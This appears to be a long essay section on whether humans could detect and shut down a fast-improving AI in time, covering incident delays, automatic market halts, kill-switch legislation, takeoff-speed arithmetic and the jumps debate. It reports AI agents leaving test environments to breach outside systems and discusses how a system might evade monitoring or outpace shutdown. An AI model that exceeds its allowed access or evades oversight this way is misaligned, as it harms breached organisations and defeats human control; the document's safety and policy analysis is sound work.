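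OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This is an ordinary reason for delay, and similar ones will arise in the next incident. A company that reports early may have to correct its mistakes in public, but waiting for accurate findings leaves the victim unable to respond. The four-week wait did little known harm here because the agent had only reached statistics, but it would have mattered a great deal if the agent had still been active inside the system.

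### How much these dates can tell us

The records of the other incidents are less complete. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed three breaches of real organisations by its models, in tests going back to April, so the first became public three to four months after it happened. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reported in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May.

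The most recent case looks faster. According to a Press Trust of India report from September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run because of something an agent did on 20 September. The company reported it publicly within five days, whereas the Medicare event took more than 13 weeks to be published. OpenAI may have become quicker after a summer of investigations, but a single case without a detection time is weak evidence for that.

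These cases may exaggerate how slow people are. If an engineer notices an agent misbehaving and stops it within a minute, the company has little reason to tell anybody, so quick stops rarely become public. OpenAI also ran the July test without the safeguards it uses on its public products. In its own assessment after the event, the company claims that those safeguards would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

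Detection could also take longer than eight days or eight weeks. None of these systems was superintelligent, and each was pursuing a narrow goal, such as a high test score or an answer about health spending. Hugging Face noticed an intruder making thousands of attempts in its systems over a weekend. A more capable system that wanted to stay hidden could work more slowly and leave fewer traces.

### Knight Capital and automatic halts

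Financial markets have experience with software that does damage faster than people can react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, started using new software when the New York market opened. One of its eight servers still had old code on it, which began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, the firm made more than 4 million trades and lost over 460 million dollars, or about 10 million dollars a minute.

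Unlike the defenders in the AI incidents, Knight owned the servers, wanted to stop the trades, and faced software that did nothing to resist. Even so, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that nobody acted on 97 emails mentioning an error, which Knight's systems had sent to staff before the market opened. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause and made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code on those too. They had no procedure for disconnecting the system before investigating.

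Exchanges deal with this by automating the first decision to stop trading. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in its main stock-index future for five seconds, which is barely enough time for a person to read a warning. Prices stopped falling and began to recover. American exchanges now also pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays outside a set range, and halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close.

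Automatic halts remove the human delay but cause false alarms. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that had fallen much further than the shares they held. The pauses made it harder for traders to value the funds. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt with tighter limits. It closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and the regulator withdrew it that same week.

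An AI developer could install a similar cut-off, for example one that ends a test whenever an agent contacts an address outside the test environment. But it could produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes 1,000 test runs a day and one run in 10,000 is dangerous. A cut-off that catches 99 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones would stop about ten harmless runs a day and one dangerous run about every ten days, or roughly 100 false alarms for each real one. If staff had to approve each stop by hand, they would probably get into the habit of refusing.

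The harm from those false alarms depends on what the cut-off stops. Ending a harmless test by mistake wastes some computing time and annoys a researcher, who can restart it, but ten mistaken shutdowns a day of a model that hospitals and banks rely on would be intolerable. Automatic stops are therefore easiest to justify inside a developer's own laboratory, which is also where the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running. Markets are also easier to monitor than AI systems, because every trade passes through an exchange and a price is a single number that a simple rule can check. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI system is out of control.

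### An exercise with American officials

Governments might also have to decide before they know what they are dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour exercise that RAND held in 2025. The 50 participants played the president's senior national-security advisers. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

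In the first half, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading. The agents do not communicate, and their aims are unknown.

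All four groups spent much of the first half trying to work out who was responsible, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had attacked, they thought they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government can't easily prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

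The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services. A government could therefore begin some shutdowns before it knew who was responsible. But the players doubted that the United States could switch off vulnerable machines widely. They had no detailed list of what to disconnect first and did not know how much harm disconnecting it would do. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as it had in the story.

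The exercise's designers chose the one-week gap, so it does not measure how long attribution takes, but the gap was realistic. Hugging Face said publicly on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but OpenAI did not establish whose system it was until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI then came forward, whereas a hostile government or a company that feared ruin might keep quiet.

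### Laws and bills on emergency shutdown

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

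Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped for a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A company would have to report an incident to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That limit would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI went public the day after it identified its agents. In the Medicare case, the deadline would have fallen around the end of August, about ten days before OpenAI sent its email but still more than ten weeks after the event. The report would also have gone to the American government, which might not have passed it on to Australia. Such a deadline could shorten the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, but not the longer delay before discovery.

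Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has occurred. The bill sets no time limit for this. Incidents would include an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so the government could act before anyone died. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail automatically if the department did not decide it within five days.

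The bill's biggest gap may be its exclusion of incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests that deliberately look for weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast leaves open whether the bill would cover the attack. One could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A company's lawyers could reply that the test was still running. The draft on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the drafters may not have considered this kind of case.

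European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never released carried out most of the July attack. If the most capable systems spend their first months inside a laboratory, rules that begin at release will miss the period when an early warning would be most useful.

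Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on 14 September that the British government had rejected calls to create a switch. The full headline quotes the argument that Britain would still face "the super intelligences created in the US". A British order could not shut down a data centre in Texas, but it could shut down one in Britain and cut British customers off from a foreign service. The argument is therefore a better reason to work with other governments than to have no powers.

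### Sabotage by a rival state

If a developer and its own government fail to act, another country might. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence unchallenged, because the rival might gain permanent dominance or lose control of its system, and either outcome would threaten everyone else. A threatened state could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, with attacks on power supplies or data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that the threat alone would keep states from racing to build superintelligence.

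The one real advantage of sabotage as a kill switch is that the people who would use it do not work for the developer or profit from the system. A developer that had come to depend on its AI, or to trust it too much, could not veto their decision.

But the rival has to notice the danger in time, and it would usually see less than the developer does. Satellites can show a new data centre, and the centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, but neither reveals what a model is doing. In July 2026 OpenAI had the logs, the monitoring tools and the staff who had set up the test, and it still took more than eight days to notice an attack by its own agents. A foreign intelligence service would need a spy or stolen access to the developer's systems to learn as much. Its report would then have to reach a head of government, who would want to be sure before attacking another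 country.

A state could avoid some of this delay by acting on cruder signs, such as a training run above a certain size, but it would have to accept false alarms, and acting on one could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make the rules of escalation clear in advance and allow some inspection of each other's projects, which would reduce the risk of a mistake. Inspections would also give a rival earlier warning if the takeoff lasted long enough for inspectors to visit, report and persuade their government.

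## How fast would a takeoff have to be to outrun the switch?

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack took about eight and a half days. That might be fast enough even against a far more capable system, if the system took months to become dangerous. To estimate how fast a takeoff would have to be for a shutdown to fail, we can put numbers on the response time, R, and the window, W.

### Steady doublings

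Suppose a system's capability has to double *k* times between the first sign people would act on and the point of no return, and each doubling takes a time *d*. Then

W = *k* × *d*

and shutdown fails when *d* is less than R ÷ *k*. If three doublings separate the two points and people need nine days to respond, they lose only if each doubling takes less than three days. For comparison, the length of task that AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every four months, or 120 days. Progress would have to become about 40 times faster to beat a nine-day response.

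A government would probably need longer. Suppose it takes 90 days, close to the 84 days that passed before Australia's government heard from OpenAI about the Medicare portal. Shutdown then fails if doublings take less than 30 days, which is only four times faster than the recent pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time nearer three months, so progress would only have to become three times faster.

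OpenAI now aims to respond much more quickly. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert should go out within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The one-hour total is a target, and it doesn't include any time before the system detects the activity.

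With *k* = 3, a stop within an hour fails only if each doubling takes less than 20 minutes, which is over 8,000 times faster than the recent pace. Chan and colleagues note that a single large training run can take three months or more. Doublings that short would therefore require a way to improve models that almost entirely avoids long training.

The table gives the doubling time below which shutdown fails, with the necessary speed-up over a four-month doubling in brackets.

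| Response time | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, with an automatic stop | 1 hour (2,880 times) | 20 minutes (8,640 times) | 6 minutes (28,800 times) |
| Nine days | 9 days (13 times) | 3 days (40 times) | 22 hours (130 times) |
| 90 days | 90 days (1.3 times) | 30 days (4 times) | 9 days (13 times) |

How short a takeoff must be to outrun each response also depends on how much of the takeoff the window covers. If it covers a quarter, a 90-day response fails in any takeoff shorter than about a year, a nine-day response in one shorter than 36 days, and a one-hour response in one shorter than four hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the "rapid takeoff" position as the view that years of progress could happen in months or weeks. A six-month takeoff would leave a window of about 45 days, enough for the developer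 but not for the government, while a three-week takeoff would leave about five days, too few for either.

### The unknown number of doublings

Nobody knows *k*, and changing it from 1 to 10 changes every threshold in the table by a factor of ten. No existing index measures how well an AI system could defeat a shutdown. The four-month figure describes task length, mostly in software. A system that progresses from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks may be no better at evading its operators, or it may have gained the last skill it needed to evade them.

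Even "a doubling of capability" has no agreed meaning. Economic models of AI progress often use one number for the quality of AI software. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear how much this number should rise when a system does the same work more cheaply, compared with when it does work that earlier systems could not do.

The closest thing to such a scale is the set of named levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded how well a model could act on its own. At "medium" it could reliably carry out a varied chain of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server. One way to reach "critical" was to be able to survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal human instruction, and the framework warned that such a model might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The levels rank these abilities but don't measure how many doublings separate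 them.

A developer can't work out *k* from its success with today's systems either. Even if it has stopped every incident so far, the point of no return could be one doubling away or ten. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN General Assembly's scientific panel on AI: being able to prevent a critical incident now gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

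The distance can also change, because people improve their safeguards in the meantime. If each doubling of the AI's capability comes with safeguards that move the point of no return *s* doublings further away, then

W = *k* × *d* ÷ (1 − *s*)

At *s* = 0.5, the system needs six doublings to close a gap of three, and people have twice as long. If *s* reaches 1, the system never closes the gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that speed alone does not prove danger. AI may change faster than people can assess the changes and respond, but existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold a system back until better controls are ready.

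### Doublings that get shorter

If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose each takes a fraction *q* of the time the last one took. The doublings then take *d*, *dq*, *dq*² and so on, and adding up *k* of them gives

W = *d*(1 − *q*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

When *q* is below 1, W never exceeds *d* ÷ (1 − *q*), however large *k* is.

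Suppose the first doubling after the alarm takes four days and *k* is 3. If every doubling takes four days, W is 12 days and a nine-day response succeeds. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the three take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 days and the response fails. It would still fail if the point of no return were ten doublings away, because those would take just under eight days. If progress gets harder and each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, the first three take 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 days.

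The time left to respond also depends on how far the acceleration has gone when the alarm comes. Chan and colleagues calculate this for a case in which AI does all AI research. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, though both figures are uncertain. These are doublings of software quality, so they can't be compared directly with doublings of task length. If the alarm came at the start, the next three doublings would take about ten and a half months. If it came after nine doublings, about 17 months later, the next three would take only 27 days. That would still be enough time for a developer that needed nine days to respond, but not for a government that needed 90.

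With these figures, extending the formula indefinitely gives infinitely many doublings in under 19 months, which is unrealistic. Chan and colleagues point out that models of this type break down at that extreme, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

The window for responding can shrink even while AI development is officially paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which the leading country and a follower both hold back. If the follower secretly advances, the leader must detect this and implement a response in less time than the follower needs to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, that catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. A nine-month response would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The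 paper's remedies are a response standard that changes with the date, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards.

### One training run that crosses the gap

So far we have assumed that some system shows an alarming sign before any system becomes impossible to stop. But a single training run might take a developer from a model that worried nobody to one that can defeat a shutdown as soon as it can act. W is then zero, and no response is fast enough. Researchers disagree about how often capabilities jump, but a developer can prepare for a jump without knowing the answer.

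A new model cannot do anything until somebody runs it and gives it some means of acting. Until then, its developer can take as long as it likes to test the model, so the outcome depends on what the developer finds. But developers often let models act before training is finished. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, the model may run programs and use other tools. Waiting until training ends to test the model would therefore be too late.

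OpenAI warned in its 2023 framework that a concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip people's ability to anticipate and react. To catch such a burst, the company said it would test models at every doubling of "effective compute" during training, a rule the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the training methods use it. A run that used eight times as much effective compute as the previous model's would be tested three times after passing the old total. This could divide one large jump into three smaller steps, provided the dangerous ability grew fairly smoothly. Thezvi worries that something discontinuous could happen and the developer would fail to anticipate it.

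Tests scheduled this way also become less frequent as training goes on. If the developer uses its chips at a steady rate, the last doubling takes up half the run. In a 90-day run, the final four tests would fall on about days 11, 22, 45 and 90, leaving about six weeks between the last two. A developer worried about sudden changes would also need to test at fixed time intervals.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release for systems that reach "critical" capability. It also notes that the company can sometimes improve models without a major new training run, so tests tied to such runs would miss some improvements. In August 2026 the company announced that it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run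 on hold while it gathered such evidence from smaller ones.

These tests help only if they reveal what the model can do. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer sees the same result as for a harmless model and goes ahead. With a window of zero, the developer gets no later warning in time to correct the mistake.

### How fast a system can act

A system that is already capable enough does not need to improve further, so W depends on how quickly it can carry out a plan. Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens, based on the average number that models produced in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, a model would produce that many in 83 minutes, about six times faster than the researcher.

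At that speed, one copy working around the clock could do about 155 working days of work during a nine-day response, but less than one day's work if it were stopped within an hour. A thousand copies could do a thousand times as much if they could divide the work among themselves.

The physicist Aguirre (2023) claims in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. By the same estimate, working 300 times faster than a researcher would require generating more than 5,000 tokens a second. The system would also spend some time waiting, since a program that takes ten minutes to run still takes ten minutes however fast the model writes. A factor of 300 is far below the factor of a million in Vinge's story of the prisoner, but it would still give the system more than a month of working days during a one-hour meeting.

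People can't supervise such a system by reading everything it writes. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need about 26 hours to read what one copy produces in 83 minutes. OpenAI therefore uses software to check every token first and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

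*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, lists a controller that is too slow as one cause of losing control. A controller that can't react in time may have to act on predictions instead, and its predictions about a complex, fast system may be poor. An automatic cut-off avoids some of this problem because people can decide in advance which actions should trigger it.

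### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a very simple program, spread faster than people could respond. It began infecting computers shortly before 05:30 Universal Time, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within about three minutes, infected machines were trying more than 55 million addresses a second. The spread slowed largely because they had used up the capacity of their networks.

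Administrators at many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. But even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so they relieved network congestion but did not limit the spread. W was therefore about ten minutes at most, and people would have had to recognise the worm and agree on a response within that time.

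Comparing Slammer with an earlier worm, Code Red, shows how much the doubling time matters. Going from 1,000 infected machines to 64,000 takes six doublings. That would take 51 seconds at Slammer's early rate, but 3 hours and 42 minutes at the rate of Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes in July 2001. A one-hour response could interrupt Code Red partway through but would be far too slow for Slammer. Even with the extra time to respond, defenders did not stop Code Red from infecting more than 359,000 machines in a day.

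Slammer spread fast because it was small and simple. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, whereas Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message and could send itself to the next address without waiting. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted airline flights, cash machines and the computers of an emergency call centre.

The defenders were also lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did. Moore and colleagues add that if the worm had gone dormant after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. They conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Preparation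 would have worked too, because Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, and machines with the patch were safe however fast the worm spread.

A large AI model could not spread as fast as the Slammer worm by copying its own weights. A trillion-byte file takes over two hours to send through a billion-bit-per-second connection, while Slammer's 404 bytes take about three millionths of a second. An AI system could still do damage at Slammer's speed by releasing a small program to act for it.

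### Acting in the physical world

Plans that involve physical objects usually take longer, because thinking faster does not make concrete set, cells grow or a lorry arrive any sooner. If a plan takes a person 10 days of thought and 90 days of waiting, a system that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over 90 days.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that must make a discovery before they can act, testing one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose a useful hypothesis, but its tests take just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one, so the difference mostly reflects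 that assumption.

In the simulation, an agent that deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, can be at most nine times faster than one that does so 10 percent of the time. Once an agent wastes almost no tests, more intelligence can do little to speed up the search. In the digital setting, the better agent finished 8.6 times faster than the weaker one, but only 2.8 times faster when some steps also required a slow authorisation. Required authorisations could therefore lengthen W even for a very intelligent system, as long as it could not get around them.

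Some plans avoid most of these delays. Luuk accepts that a purely digital plan could move much faster, and so could one that uses existing dangerous equipment when the only barrier is a permission. In the second case, physical harm could follow within seconds of the digital step.

Physical delays can also slow the defenders more than the attacker. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Similarly, a shutdown takes hours if staff have to drive to several data centres, however quickly everyone agreed to it.

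## Do AI capabilities arrive in jumps?

People can respond to a growing danger only if they see it growing. A capability jump is a single-step gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. A large enough jump would leave no time to respond, so it matters how common jumps are. Researchers have argued about this since 2008. At first they argued mostly by analogy, because there was little AI progress to measure, but they can now compare several years of measurements with what each side expected.

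### Chimpanzees and the last gear

The debate began on a blog in late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had co-founded an institute to study the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and have much the same brain anatomy, but only humans build cities. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) took this as a hint that general intelligence may have a threshold, and that an AI project might therefore go from mediocre to astonishing after a few final changes.

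He called the hint a light one and raised the main objection himself, which is that the two lines of descent separated millions of years ago, long enough for many separate improvements to add up. His earlier essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes such a cascade. Guessing what others are thinking may have helped our ancestors to understand themselves, which may have helped with language, which brought politics and rewarded quick wits. Each step made the next more likely, and together they look like a single leap in hindsight. But a cascade that takes millions of years is sudden only by the standards of evolution, and if AI went through something similar over five years, people would have that long to observe it.

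Yudkowsky's other sources of jumps don't depend on biology. One is insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. A team with such an insight into intelligence could pull ahead of its rivals at once. Yudkowsky expected another jump when an AI became able to do AI theory itself. He also thought that a slowly improving system might suddenly obtain thousands of times more computing power.

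His clearest example of a smooth cause with an abrupt effect is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction sustains itself if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least 1 more to split, and otherwise levels off. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach an average of 1 between layers 56 and 57. At 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off, but with layer 57 in place and the control rod far enough out, the average was 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that he let it run, increasing about 16,000 times.

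The reactor is an example of a tiny change with an enormous effect, but Fermi knew beforehand which layer would make the difference. Commenters on the essay pointed out that he had a precise model, while Yudkowsky had offered nothing comparable for AI. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because real progress would involve too many bottlenecks and lucky finds. Another reader answered that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't rule out a six-month takeoff either. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds people would find comfortable are a small part of a very wide range, so a self-improving AI would probably be far slower or far faster. The reader objected that people would do all the early work of improving the system, so its progress would at first be tied to human schedules.

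In a longer 2013 paper, Yudkowsky reframed the question as how much extra ability a given amount of extra thinking produces. He again drew on human evolution, in which brains grew several times larger without any sign of diminishing returns. This is evidence that progress need not stall near the human level. It is weaker evidence for a jump, since gradual progress would also produce steady returns.

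### Many small innovations

Hanson doubts that a single project could leap ahead of everyone else. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he considers a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software, and the team and its AI then quickly outgrow their rivals. He asks how they could become better at innovating than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world is also trying as hard as it can.

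Robin Hanson draws on economic research on innovation, which he says in his blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* clearly finds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations. He thinks the main reason to expect one team to jump far ahead would be that AI progress is unusually "lumpy", coming in fewer and larger pieces than progress elsewhere. He takes a similar view of intelligence itself. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he says that an insect's intelligence is largely its ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If human intelligence is similar, there is no single final piece for AI researchers to discover.

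By 2023 Hanson put the chance of the full scenario at much less than 1 percent. In that scenario, an AI also turns into an agent with radically different goals and its owners fail to notice. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes him as saying that very lumpy advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, and that all three together are rarer still. But the three may not be independent, because a lab that found a very large and general improvement would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret.

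Language models partly fit Hanson's view. In *Foom Update*, he noted that the new systems used fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms, with enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. Google researchers published the most important of those architectures, the transformer, in 2017, and every leading developer now uses some version of it, as Hanson would expect. But one general method also turned out to work for translation, programming and mathematics, which is a bigger single advance than one would expect if intelligence were thousands of separate tricks.

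Hanson's argument is mostly about whether one team pulls ahead of the others, but a shutdown could fail even if none does. If innovations spread so well that five companies' models all learned to defeat a shutdown within the same few months, people would have five systems to stop.

### A slightly worse system comes first

In 2018, Paul Christiano, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, made the most influential case for gradual progress. He argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as big an impact. So before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world within a year, somebody will have built one that transforms it over several years. He thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

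Christiano also answered the argument from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution selects for individuals that leave more descendants, and that the ability of large groups to accumulate science and technology was almost a side effect. Evolution therefore did not select for chimpanzees that were slightly better at science. AI developers do try to make every system more useful, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be doing valuable work.

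*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines this reply by asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution left a large improvement unmade because it was not selecting for that ability. Developers can overlook simple improvements even when they are looking for them. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 percent, without retraining. The model's developer was already selling access to it but had not measured this ability.

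To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this would be very fast, since output now grows by a few percent a year and takes decades to double. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

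*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that world output can also accelerate abruptly without an abrupt change in the technology. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of the economy and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Starting from 100, total output is 121 after two years, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Anyone relying on economic statistics for a warning would have noticed very little for the first two years.

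The measure has a more serious weakness for judging whether a shutdown would work, because an AI system could become impossible to stop before it had made anyone much richer. People could therefore lose control early in a takeoff that began gradually in Christiano's sense.

### Jumps in the history of technology

One way to test these analogies is to count how often technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, looked for jumps in 21 areas, from bridges to chess programs, and collected data on 38 trends.

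The researchers measured each jump in years. They estimated how fast a quantity had been growing, then calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out from it.

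Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these. The events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph, the first intercontinental missile and a new family of superconductors. The researchers picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the proportion with large robust jumps, about a third, is a rough upper limit for similar technologies. Such jumps were also rare, at about one per thousand years of each trend.

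Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several possible reasons for the jump, including a new physical phenomenon, a huge budget, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material.

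The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, but aircraft had not suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, so sixteen years of steady improvement in speed appeared in the crossing record all at once. Grace notes that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

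The estimated size of a jump also depends on what the researchers thought the earlier trend was. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was roughly 400 years early. But a curve that grows faster than an exponential fits the earlier ships better, and on that curve it was only 11 or 13 years early. The same problem affects AI because its rate of progress has changed within the past few years.

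The two AI trends in the study were smooth, though two are too few to settle whether AI capabilities arrive in jumps. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, and chess programs improved so evenly that a result four years early stands out on the graph. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, nearly always at the same time as a jump, so a jump may signal faster progress to come.

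### The quarrel over "emergent abilities"

In a 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues described language-model abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which they called "emergent". On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose steeply once the models were large enough. Many readers took the paper as evidence that dangerous abilities could appear without warning.

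Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of the apparent jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a five-digit answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3 percent, and one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time scores about 59 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the sudden gains became gradual.

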